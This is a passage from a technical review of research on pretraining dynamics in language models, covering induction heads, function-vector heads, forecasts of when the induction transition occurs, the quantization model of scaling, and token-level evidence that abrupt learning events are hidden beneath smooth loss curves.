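Each head learns its own blend s between 0 and 1. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so the circuit needs only one layer. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the transition, unlike ordinary one-layer models, and two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than unmodified ones. Barez and colleagues point out that this is evidence that forming the circuit causes the ability, whereas removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it then. But the smeared-key models had only one or two layers.

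In the second experiment, Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads from trained small models. In models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. In models with MLP blocks, the evidence was only suggestive, because some in-context learning could come from interactions between the MLP blocks and the heads. They did not run these tests on the series of large models.

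| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | 13 million to 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and score change together | Correlational | Correlational | Correlational, with 14 or 15 snapshots |
| Smeared keys | Interventional | Interventional | Not run; weak support by inference |
| Removing heads | Causal, strong | Causal, strong for some of the gain and medium for most of it | Not run |

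For the large models, the argument rests mainly on continuity, because all the curves look alike from the smallest model to the largest. The main alternative, which Olsson and colleagues raise, is that larger models have room for many other circuits that combine heads across layers. If these form at the same time as the induction heads, they could together contribute more than the induction heads do.

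Later work has strengthened the causal case, again mostly at small scale. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 numbers to describe the training of a toy transformer. Three grew large, and together they correspond exactly to the steps of an induction head. Their growth drove the drop in loss, and was slightly faster without the other 16.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, intervened on the training data of ordinary language models. They used four sizes of Pythia, an open model family with public checkpoints from early in training, ranging from 14 to 160 million parameters. For each training sample in the critical window, they estimated how much a given head's score would change if the sample had slightly more weight. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and database rows. When they retrained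 the models, ignoring these samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or duplicating randomly chosen samples had little effect.

In-context learning improved or worsened along with the induction heads, which Chen and colleagues present as direct causal evidence that the two are linked. It is good evidence, but repetitive text could also train other mechanisms that use context. They also traced influential samples in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining those models was too expensive.

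### The heads that encode a task

The phrase "in-context learning" covers two abilities. In the 2022 experiments, it meant that a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. More often it means few-shot learning, in which the model applies a task to a new case after seeing some examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a capable model continues with "late". The prompt contains no earlier "early" for an induction head to match, so literal copying does not give the answer.

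Function-vector heads offer another explanation for few-shot learning. These heads encode the task shown in the examples as a vector, and adding that vector to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples. To find them, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task, and replace the head's output with its average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

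*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. The scores still correlate. In most models, a top head of one kind ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

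This correlation distorts a simple removal experiment. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks fell, though less than when they removed the strongest function-vector heads. They then repeated the test, sparing any head in the top 2% of the other kind. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it considerably. The difference grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds mattered about equally.

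The pattern is different on the 2022 measure, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank with model size. Neither removal had a clear effect in the smallest models. So induction heads still help larger models predict over long contexts, but they do not appear to drive few-shot learning once training is finished. Olsson and colleagues had allowed for something like this, since they considered their case stronger for the moment of the transition than for the end of training.

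The removal experiment also has limits. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, while the larger removals took out up to 20%, or about 200. Removing function-vector heads could therefore also remove many moderately strong induction heads. Another head may also take over when an induction head is removed, which would make the removed head look unimportant.

Training checkpoints suggest that the induction transition matters more than it appears to in the finished models. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, strengthened sharply and then leveled off. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. At 2.1 million tokens per step, those points are about 2 billion and 34 billion tokens into training. Many of the heads that became function-vector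 heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Consistent with this, few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept improving slowly afterwards. They also consider that a head may perform both functions at once, and that its induction score falls only because its attention is divided between them. This second explanation does not easily account for why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much harm. Researchers could test the stepping-stone idea directly by preventing induction heads from forming during training and checking whether function-vector heads still appear.

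### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tried to calculate the time of the transition before a run begins. They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, varying the batch size B (the number of text sequences per step) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). To date the transition, they fitted three straight segments to the highest prefix-matching score in the model and took the first bend. With six Pythia models added, they had 35 runs, which gave

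steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after about 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. Doubling the context size makes them form after 35% fewer steps but 30% more tokens. So the transition does not happen at a fixed number of steps or tokens when the training set-up changes.

The number of parameters had no detectable effect, so the formula leaves it out. Even at the edge of the 95% confidence interval, a model ten times larger would form its induction heads only about a third later. This is encouraging for transfer, but the range of sizes is narrower than Aoyama and colleagues claim. They describe it as more than three orders of magnitude, but 6.9 billion parameters is only about 140 times 50 million. All the Pythia models also used the same batch size and context size, so above 350 million parameters they tested the formula at only one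 setting.

The reported correlation between predicted and observed tokens is 0.986, but this overstates how well the formula fits. The number of tokens equals steps × B × C, and B and C varied enormously, so even a rule that predicted the same number of steps for every run would correlate well with the observed tokens. Predicting the steps for runs left out of the fit is a fairer test, and the formula still does well on it, mostly explaining 80 to 90% of the variation.

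For the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon run, the formula puts the start of the transition near step 120, or 2.4 billion tokens. This assumes a context of 8,000 tokens, as in the early training of the team's largest model, so that each batch of 19.9 million tokens held about 2,500 sequences. The forecast is close to the window from 2022, but there are two reasons to expect the heads to form later. The runs behind the formula used at most about 2 million tokens per step, and increasing the batch size beyond 128 brought the transition forward less and less. The formula also has no term for the learning rate. Aoyama and colleagues trained all their models with the same peak rate, while the K2-Horizon rate would still be far below its peak at step 120.

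Repetition in the data had a different effect from batch and context size. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of passages containing a repeated pair of tokens, induction heads did not start forming significantly earlier or later, but they strengthened faster. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. The slower strengthening with less repetition is compatible with the delays that Chen and colleagues produced by ignoring repetitive samples, since a score that climbs more slowly reaches any given level later.

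A further experiment used artificial text to find the boundary below which the heads fail to form. It varied how often a token reappears in a passage (the frequency f) and how often the same token then follows it as before (the reliability r). The fitted boundary is

r = 0.156 / f^0.378.

If one position in ten repeats an earlier token, for example, the same continuation must follow about 37% of the time. The result depends more than twice as strongly on how reliably the continuation repeats as on how often tokens repeat, which makes sense because copying doesn't help when a repeated token's continuation is unpredictable.

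Models that form induction heads earlier do not necessarily reach a lower final loss. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, larger batches made the transition happen earlier and lowered the final loss until the batch reached 64 sequences. Beyond that, the final loss rose again, although the heads still formed early. This is probably because every run had the same budget of a billion tokens, so a larger batch left fewer training steps for learning everything else. Varying the context size gave a similar V-shaped curve.

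### How far the case transfers

Of the five claims that "transfer" can mean, the best supported is that the transition occurs in large models. Several groups have found induction heads in separately trained model families. The main doubt is how sharp the change is, since sparse checkpoints make that hard to judge. The forecast of when the transition occurs is unusually good for this field, but it is still an extrapolation at frontier batch sizes.

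The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker. Different circuits can meet the behavioural definition of an induction head, and Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second design in GPT-2, in which the earlier head passes on the position of a token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it. A progress measure based on the weights of the first circuit could miss the second, while the prefix-matching score would detect both. The few-shot experiments also show that how models use induction heads changes with size. Studying only the 70-million-parameter Pythia model would have led researchers to overestimate how much few-shot learning depends on these heads in a model a hundred times larger.

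The transition is visible in the loss curve, whereas even the emergence of arithmetic would have a microscopic effect on it, as Olsson and colleagues note. But induction heads have so far provided little advance warning, because the prefix-matching score rises with the transition rather than well before it. In one 125-million-parameter model, Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy at completing repeated pairs improved slightly later than the heads' score. The choice of measure may explain this lag, since accuracy counts a prediction only when the correct token ranks first, and the average rank of the correct token improved at about the same time as the heads' score. The local learning coefficient, a general measure of a network's complexity, also changes around known stages of training such as this one, but researchers have matched those changes to the stages only in hindsight.

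Induction heads are probably not a typical case. Almost any text contains repetition, so nearly every batch trains them. When Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the training samples, the induction scores still rose noticeably. The most influential samples were also spread evenly over the period studied, so no particular document triggered the change. The researchers describe the heads as forming through a steady accumulation of training. The circuit is also simple, and it forms before a model has learned much else.

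A dangerous capability would presumably emerge much later in training than induction heads, depend on less common text and draw on many components. Function-vector heads fit that description better, and they developed gradually in the same Pythia models. This suggests that later and more complex abilities may arrive without a jump. The evidence is not decisive, because the function-vector curve averages over many heads and dozens of tasks, which could hide sudden improvements on single tasks.

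## Why can many abrupt changes add up to a smooth loss curve?

A model could learn every skill abruptly and still have a smooth loss curve if each skill affects only a small share of tokens and the changes come at different times. The mathematics is sound, and theorists have proved versions of it for simple networks, but it is much less certain that language models learn this way. A smooth curve can't settle the question, because gradual learning would produce one too.

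### Who proposed it, and what it assumes

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an early version of the research on modular addition, bases its explanation on how circuits form. While both heads of an induction circuit are weak, improving either one barely lowers the loss, so training changes them slowly. As one head improves, the other becomes more useful, and progress speeds up until the circuit is complete.

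Nanda and Lieberum predicted, in a section titled "Phase Changes are Everywhere", that a large model's loss curve is the sum of many small phase transitions. They had seen this on a small scale. In one of their toy tasks, the network had to find the only number above 9 in a sequence and repeat it, which takes ten rules, one for each possible number. Each rule showed its own phase transition. They labelled the extension to real language models as speculation.

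Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea into a quantitative theory. They call skills quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy, and they assume three things:

1. Skills are discrete. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which skills it has.
2. Some skills lower the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns them in that order.
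3. The frequency with which skills help prediction follows a power law. The kth skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is some positive number.

The power law also makes nearly every skill rare. With a = 0.5, the most common skill helps on 38% of tokens, the tenth on 1.2%, and the 10,000th on about one token in 2.6 million.

### Deriving the curve

In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one skill, and learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount for every skill. The excess loss is the part that further learning could still remove. After the model has learned n skills, the excess comes from all the skills it still lacks:

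excess loss ∝ Σ k^−(1+a), summed over all k > n, ≈ ∫ k^−(1+a) dk from n to infinity = n^−a / a.

So the excess loss falls as n^−a. With a = 0.5, the model has to learn four times as many skills to halve it.

To get a curve over training time, one needs to know when the model learns each skill. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a skill's learning time may be proportional to 1/frequency, because rarer skills contribute less to each weight update. The kth skill then arrives at a time proportional to k^(1+a), which means that by time t the model has learned a number of skills proportional to t^(1/(1+a)). Putting this in place of n gives

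excess loss ∝ t^(−a/(1+a)).

With a = 0.5, the exponent is −1/3, so halving the excess loss takes eight times as much training. In this theory the loss falls in steps, but the steps soon become too small to see.

A similar argument applies to model size. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, so the excess loss falls as N^−a. The skills don't need to bring equal gains either. Michaud and colleagues tried several alternatives to that assumption and found exact power laws or close approximations.

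They also built an artificial task that meets the assumptions. Each input contains 100 random bits and a label that specifies one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the answer is whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. Any two of those bits give no information about the answer, so partial knowledge of a subtask doesn't improve the network's predictions. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4, so in a batch of 20,000 examples, the most common subtask came up about 6,900 times and the rarest about once.

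A network with one hidden layer learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Its loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while its average loss over all 500 fell smoothly and close to the predicted power law. Abrupt learning on individual subtasks can therefore produce a smooth average, but the experiment can't show that text is made up of such subtasks, because the researchers built them into the training data.

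### How visible is one skill?

Learning the kth skill removes an amount of loss proportional to k^−(1+a), at a point when the remaining excess is proportional to k^−a / a. Dividing the one by the other gives the fraction of the excess loss that disappears:

fractional drop ≈ a / k.

This result depends only on the order in which the model learns the skills and on the power law, not on how long each skill takes to learn. For real language models, the exponent a may be much smaller than 0.5. Michaud and colleagues compared the finished Pythia models and found that loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, which corresponds to a in their theory. That fit leaves out the largest model, which did not follow the trend.

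| Skill | Share of tokens it helps (a = 0.5) | Drop in excess loss (a = 0.5) | Drop in excess loss (a = 0.083) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.2% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 100th | 0.04% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| 1,000th | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.008% |
| 10,000th | 0.00004% | 0.005% | 0.0008% |

In this theory, induction heads would be a skill with a very small k, which would explain why they leave a visible bump. The theory ranks skills only by how much they help to predict text, so a dangerous capability might come far down the list. A skill that helps on one token in 2.6 million may still matter a great deal to people.

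Loss curves are noisy, partly because every batch contains different text. If the losses on single tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 2, the average over a batch of 19.9 million tokens, as in the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon run, would vary by about 2/√19,900,000, or 0.00045, between batches. The true figure is larger because tokens from the same document tend to be easy or hard together. If the excess loss is 1.0, learning the 10,000th skill lowers it by 0.00005, about a ninth of the estimated noise.

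Measuring every checkpoint on the same held-out text removes the differences between batches, though the loss still fluctuates as the weights change. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two training methods on 10 million held-out tokens, using five random starts for each model size. For their smallest models, the average difference in loss was only about 0.006, yet the same method did better for every start. This gives a rough idea of what careful measurement can detect, although a comparison of finished runs is weak evidence about noise from step to step. The 0.006 difference is still 120 times the drop in loss from the 10,000th skill.

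Averaging over many steps would reduce the noise further, but the model keeps learning in the meantime. If it learns its 10,000th skill at the end of a run of 1.1 million steps and a = 0.5, it is then learning a new skill about every 165 steps. Reducing the noise to a third of the drop would require averaging about 1,500 steps on each side of it, and the model learns nine more skills in 1,500 steps. Even a noise-free curve would not help much if the checkpoints were 250 steps apart.

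### Models that can be solved exactly

The quantization model assumes when each skill arrives. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the timing from the training process itself, using the same kind of parity tasks. They gave each skill two adjustable numbers, whose product is the strength with which the model uses the skill. Each number grows in proportion to the other, so both grow slowly while they are small and then speed up. This is the feedback that Nanda and Lieberum described, reduced to two parts. The strength R of the kth skill follows an S-shaped curve:

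R(t) / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R(0) − 1) × e^(−2 η p S t)),

where S is the strength at which the skill is fully learned, R(0) the strength at the start, η the learning rate and p the frequency of the skill. Frequency and time appear only as a product, so a skill that is ten times rarer follows the same curve, stretched to ten times the length. The learning time is therefore proportional to 1/frequency, as Michaud and colleagues had assumed, and the exponents for time and model size come out the same as theirs.

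Because of this stretching, late skills do not arrive very abruptly when measured in training steps, which on this account is partly why the loss curve is smooth. If a skill starts at a millionth of its final strength, it climbs from 10 to 90% in about a third of the time it took to get halfway. A skill that gets halfway after 1,000 steps makes the climb in about 320 steps. One that gets halfway after a million steps needs about 320,000, too long to count as a phase transition. The climbs also overlap. With a = 0.5, more than 2,000 skills are between 10 and 90% when the 10,000th is halfway.

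A real network has to discover the skills that the formula has built in. Nam and colleagues allowed for this with a single constant, which slows the learning that the formula predicts by a factor of 22. They set the constant using a two-layer network trained on one skill, and the formula then predicted when a network trained on five skills would learn each of them. They report an equivalent result for a small transformer. These are good predictions for one adjustable constant, but five skills are very few. The model also uses squared error instead of the loss used for language models, and every input belongs to exactly one skill, so learning one skill can't help or disturb another.

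Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, drop the assumption that skills can't interfere. They study a two-layer "student" network that learns to imitate a two-layer "teacher", where each teacher neuron counts as a skill. A student neuron may be drawn towards several teacher neurons at once, and the student neurons also affect one another through the shared loss. Ren and colleagues prove that the student nevertheless learns the different teacher neurons approximately independently. Once the student has matched a teacher neuron, that neuron no longer contributes to the error and stops influencing how the others are learned.

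They also prove that each of these changes is sharp. The student has made almost no progress on a given teacher neuron until shortly before a certain time, and shortly after that time it has matched the neuron almost completely. The interval between these two points shrinks relative to the learning time as the number of input dimensions grows. When the strengths of the teacher neurons follow a power law, the total error again falls smoothly as a power law.

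In the teacher-student model, a teacher neuron that contributes a hundredth as much to the squared error takes the student about ten times as long to learn, compared with a hundred times in the quantization model. The error therefore falls as t^(−2a/(1+a)), which is twice as steep on a log-log plot as in the quantization model. The loss curve stays smooth when details of how training works change, but those details affect any forecast of when a skill will be learned.

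The proof relies on strong assumptions. The inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve, the teacher neurons respond to directions at right angles to one another, and there must be few of these neurons relative to the number of input dimensions. Training uses a fresh example at every step, which resembles single-pass pretraining. The neurons must also respond to their inputs in a way that makes learning hard to start, which guarantees a long plateau for each skill. In the model of Nam and colleagues, the product of two numbers has this effect. Both results show that abrupt learning plus a power law gives a smooth curve, but they give no reason to think that the skills in language are hard to start learning or that their usefulness follows a power law.

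### Tokens that need several skills

In the parity task, each answer depends on one skill. But to predict the next token of a physics article, a model might use grammar, the topic, the author's style and some physics. Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if the model's loss on it depends on a single skill, and polygenic if several skills contribute. The terms come from genetics, where some inherited diseases depend on a single gene, while many genes contribute to a person's height.

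If the theory is right, the loss on a monogenic token, which depends on one skill, drops once, when the model learns that skill. The loss on a polygenic token, which depends on several, falls in smaller steps, and with enough skills the steps merge into a smooth curve. Smooth progress on a single token is therefore compatible with discrete skills. Michaud and colleagues expect the same pattern in benchmarks, with gradual improvement on tasks whose skills are learned far apart and sharp improvement on tasks that depend on one skill or on several learned close together.

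Michaud and colleagues looked for both kinds of token by comparing Pythia models of seven sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They used one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops may be accidents of a particular training run, as they acknowledge. Observations within a single run are more direct evidence than comparisons across model sizes, and some exist.

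Pythia's token losses also did not fall into two groups like those in the parity task, where the network has either solved a subtask or is still guessing. Losses near zero were the most common but added little to the average. The average came mainly from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7, which means the model gave the correct token a probability between about 3% and 0.1%. This is unsurprising if most tokens are polygenic, meaning that many skills help predict them. But that idea also makes the theory harder to refute, since a sharp curve can be explained by one skill and a smooth curve by many.

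One way to test the theory is to identify the skills and count how often the model uses them. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and computed how the loss on each token would respond to small changes in every weight. They grouped tokens with similar responses, on the assumption that the model uses the same internal parts to predict them. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. When the groups were ranked by size, their size fell as a power of rank with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08.

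They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures agree only because the measurement is so imprecise. The method also assumes every token is monogenic, which they consider unlikely. When they ran the same procedure on very noisy artificial data, they got similar-looking curves.

### Skills that wait for one another

The quantization model treats skills as independent, so only a skill's frequency determines when a network learns it. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which this assumption fails. They trained a two-layer network on two parity tasks, one of which came up ten times as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long expected if learning time were proportional to 1/frequency. The network began to make rapid progress on the rarer task just as it finished learning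 the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

The training algorithm can cause this even when the tasks are unrelated. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, so each skill affects the weights in proportion to its frequency. A variant called SignGD uses only the direction of the slope and moves every weight by the same amount. A common skill then determines the direction for almost every weight, and a rare one makes progress only when the common one is nearly complete. In a simplified model with two independent skills, the learning time of the rarer skill grew as 1/frequency under plain gradient descent, but levelled off at twice that of the common skill under SignGD. Adam, which is used to train many large language models, fell in between.

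Liu and colleagues express this competition as a formula for the unlearned part u of each skill:

rate at which u falls = η × p × u / (W + N₀),

where η is an effective learning rate, p the frequency of the skill, W the sum of p × u over all skills, and N₀ the capacity that noise wastes. As the model finishes the common skills, W shrinks and the others speed up. The Domino model is the extreme case, in which the network learns skills strictly one after another.

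Even if a model learns skills strictly one after another, the loss curve can be smooth. If every skill took the same number of steps, the number of skills learned, n, would grow in proportion to the number of training steps, t, and the excess loss would fall as t^−a. For language, frequency alone seems unlikely to produce a strict sequence. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the Domino effect was clear only for steep power laws and for the first few skills, while the other learning curves were smoother and overlapped. The Pythia models imply an exponent of about 1.08, which is near the flattest power law they tried.

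Skills that build on one another are a more serious problem for the argument. Liu and colleagues also found the Domino effect when one task depended on another, and Michaud and colleagues concede that a hierarchy of skills may be more realistic than a simple ranking. If many fairly common skills all required one rare skill, the model could not learn them until it had learned the rare one, but could then learn them in quick succession. The loss could then drop by far more than a/k, late in training. The conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads describes a dependency of this kind, although function-vector heads strengthened slowly once they appeared. A smooth loss curve is some evidence that large bottlenecks are rare in pretraining, but it does not rule out small ones.

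### Gradual learning would look the same

Michaud and colleagues assume that everything a model learns is discrete, and they call this "probably our riskiest assumption". They accept that a smooth underlying process might explain gradual improvement more simply than many hidden steps would.

A power-law loss curve does not show whether a model learned its skills abruptly or gradually. Suppose each skill in the solvable model has one adjustable number instead of two, which removes the feedback. The model then improves on every skill from the first step, fastest at the beginning, with no plateaus or transitions. Its remaining error on a skill of frequency p shrinks as e^(−2ηpt). If the skill frequencies are proportional to k^−(1+a), the total excess loss is still proportional to t^(−a/(1+a)) once training is well under way, the same exponent as with abrupt learning. Other theories derive power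 laws without skills, for example from the number of dimensions along which the data vary.

Better scaling laws may not distinguish between the two views either. Xu and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on a limited amount of text. The standard formula, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, adds one term for model size and another for data, so it predicts that a shortage of data raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount. In the experiments, it raised the loss of large models more. A much better fit came from a formula based on the idea that either parameters or data can limit how many skills a model learns. But a model can have such a limit without learning in jumps, so the better fit doesn't show whether learning is abrupt. To find out, researchers have to measure single skills or tokens at closely spaced checkpoints within one run.

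## Can hidden transitions be found in real pretraining runs?

Researchers have found what look like abrupt changes hidden by the smooth loss curves of models trained on ordinary text. There is good evidence that models learn different tokens at different times, but the evidence that they learn each token abruptly is weaker, because the two main methods for finding hidden transitions can both make gradual learning look like a jump.

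### A curve for every token

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues tracked the loss on each validation token separately across checkpoints. Here, a token is one position in one text, so each occurrence of a word counts as a separate token.

In the curves they show, the loss on a token stays high for a while, falls over a limited stretch of training and then levels off. They summarized each curve by fitting a sigmoid, which is S-shaped:

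loss(t) ≈ c + Δ × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(t − τ)))].

The learning time τ is the midpoint of the drop, where the loss falls fastest. Δ is the size of the drop, c is the level at which the loss settles, and λ is the sharpness. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 4.4/λ, so a larger λ means a more abrupt change.

The speed at which a token's loss falls is then a bell-shaped pulse centred on τ. Averaging the pulses of all tokens gives the speed at which the aggregate loss falls. To find out what determines the shape of that curve, Wang and colleagues gave every token the same average pulse g and kept only the differences in learning time. If p(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ, the rebuilt speed is

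speed(t) ≈ Σ p(τ) × g(t − τ), summed over all learning times τ.

Their main run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. The curve rebuilt from these times and the shared pulse closely matched the measured one. On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first and tokens from code last. Rare tokens came later than common ones, and so did tokens that the model could predict only from a long context.

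The study covers more than 110 runs, but most of them test the effects of scale. In one series, Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times on 1 to 35 billion tokens. In another, they trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. They fitted sigmoids to each token's loss as a function of the amount of data or model size. The same decomposition worked in both series.

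The main evidence for changes within a single run comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. That run took at most 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, an estimate that counts all the model's parameters for every token. This is about an eighth of the compute used for the open 12-billion-parameter model. The learning rate stayed constant after the initial warm-up. Frontier developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which can reduce the loss on many tokens at once.

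### Would gradual learning pass the same test?

A sigmoid has only one rise or fall, so fitting one to any curve returns one main event, even if the curve is mostly noise. Finding a learning time for every token is therefore not a result in itself. Wang and colleagues reasonably describe the fit as a simple way to extract the dominant change, and they do not claim that learning follows this exact formula.

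They do not report what share of tokens the sigmoid fits well. They show a few examples followed through three runs, and 50 curves, five from each tenth of the training period, chosen because their signal was strong. They also let the fit return a rising curve, since a model can forget. Pure noise should produce about as many rises as falls, so if rises were nearly as common as falls among tokens with small changes, most of those small learning events would probably be noise.

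The typical event is also modest. The median drop is 0.815, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.3. A model that gave the correct token a 10% chance would then give it a 23% chance, which is an improvement but still leaves most of the probability on other tokens.

It is harder to determine how long the drops last. The median sharpness is 0.313, so the middle 80% of a typical drop takes about 14 units of training time, but Wang and colleagues do not state the unit. Without it, we can't tell whether a typical drop takes 1% of the run, which would clearly count as a phase transition, or 20%, which might not.

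The close match between the rebuilt curve and the measured one doesn't settle this. If every token took half the run to learn and tokens differed only in when they started, the shared pulse would be very wide, but the formula would still reproduce the aggregate curve perfectly. The match is therefore mainly a test of whether early and late tokens have similar pulses. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 19-million-parameter models without experts, using several datasets and two ways of splitting text into tokens, and the rebuilt curve explained 95.5 to 98.8% of the variation in the speed. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one architecture, but they have the same limitation.

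The similarity between pulses is also less impressive than it looks. Wang and colleagues centred the pulses, averaged them within each of seven kinds of text, and compared each average with the overall one, using a score on which 1 means an identical shape. Every kind of text scored at least 0.999. But all sigmoids produce bell-shaped pulses that differ only in height and width, and the score isn't very sensitive to width. Two ordinary bell curves, one twice as wide as the other, would still score 0.89.

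If the pulses really have the same width throughout training, that would contradict part of the theory of summed transitions. In Nam and colleagues' solvable model, a skill that takes ten times as long to learn also has a drop ten times as wide. With a constant width, late changes would be more abrupt, relative to the training time before them, than the model predicts.

### The rival curves

Wang and colleagues considered whether each token's loss falls as a power law, with no localized event. They rejected this idea because the examples they inspected did not look like power laws, but they did not fit power laws to the tokens and compare the errors.

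A power law can resemble an early jump. Suppose the part of a token's loss that training can remove falls in proportion to t^(−1/2) between steps t = 1,000 and t = 100,000. Half of the total fall happens before step 3,300. On a plot with evenly spaced steps, this looks like a steep early drop followed by a long plateau, so a sigmoid fit could misidentify it as an early learning event. Most tokens in the study have early learning times, where the two kinds of curve are hardest to tell apart. Tokens that stay on a high plateau for half the run and then improve are much better evidence of a transition, since a simple power law can't produce that shape.

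*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* also examines losses on single tokens, using OLMo-2, an open language model, trained on several amounts of text. These losses were noisy and varied widely, with no obvious shared shape, though power laws fit a substantial fraction of them well. The smooth aggregate power law appeared only after averaging over enough tokens. Both studies attribute the regularity of the loss curve to averaging, but they disagree about how the losses on single tokens behave.

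A third possibility is that the form of the loss itself slows learning. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the slowdown to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy, the standard loss on the correct token. When one continuation is much more likely than the rest, the loss and the signal for improving it both shrink as power laws. The loss then falls as t^(−1/3), even without a spread of learning times. The theory of summed transitions gives the same exponent when a = 0.5, so measuring the exponent isn't always enough to tell the two explanations apart.

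Wang and colleagues argue against explanations based on general training dynamics because the same tokens followed similar curves in three runs with different random seeds. This is good evidence that the timing of the larger drops isn't just noise. But all three runs presumably used the same softmax and loss, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of either.

How researchers divide the loss also affects the curves they see. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* groups tokens by their position in the text. It fits a hyperbolic curve to the loss by position at each point in training and tracks how the curve's parameters change. Every position mixes easy and hard tokens, so this grouping would hide sudden drops in loss even if every token had one.

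Existing data should be enough to settle much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues have released the loss curves of a million tokens along with their fitting code. Other researchers could fit a sigmoid, a power law and an exponential to these curves using only some of the checkpoints, then compare how well each function predicts the loss at the remaining checkpoints.

### Controls on artificial arithmetic

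Wang and colleagues checked the method on a task whose difficulty they controlled. They trained an eight-layer transformer to evaluate expressions with difficulty levels from one to ten. The expressions combined addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23, and only the final answer counted towards the loss. The model saw each of the 51.2 million training examples once.

The abrupt changes are much clearer here than in text. The loss on most answers stayed near the level of random guessing, then dropped to almost zero. The model learned short expressions first and long ones last. When all lengths were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. This supports the claim that the mix of difficulties shapes the average loss curve.

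The experiment shows that sigmoid fits recover transitions where they exist, but it does not test the fits on learning known to be gradual. Validating the method also requires a control task on which the model improves steadily from the first step, to check whether the analysis still finds sharp learning events.

Wang and colleagues also found evidence that doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. They restarted training at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of a 400,000-step run, each time giving extra weight to examples with a particular learning time. At each restart, the most useful examples were those with learning times close to that step. Examples that the model had not learned by the end of the original run contributed almost nothing over the next 10,000 steps. Replacing their answers with wrong ones in 5% of the training data left the validation loss nearly unchanged.

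If the model had been improving gradually on every example, training on the hard ones should have helped at least a little. The result is evidence that the plateaus are real, at least in this task. It also shows that when a model learns an example depends partly on the data mixture. Raising the sampling share of the right examples by 10 percentage points brought their transitions forward, and the model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. A developer who changed the mixture would need to adjust a forecast of learning times based on one run.

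### Using learning times to choose data

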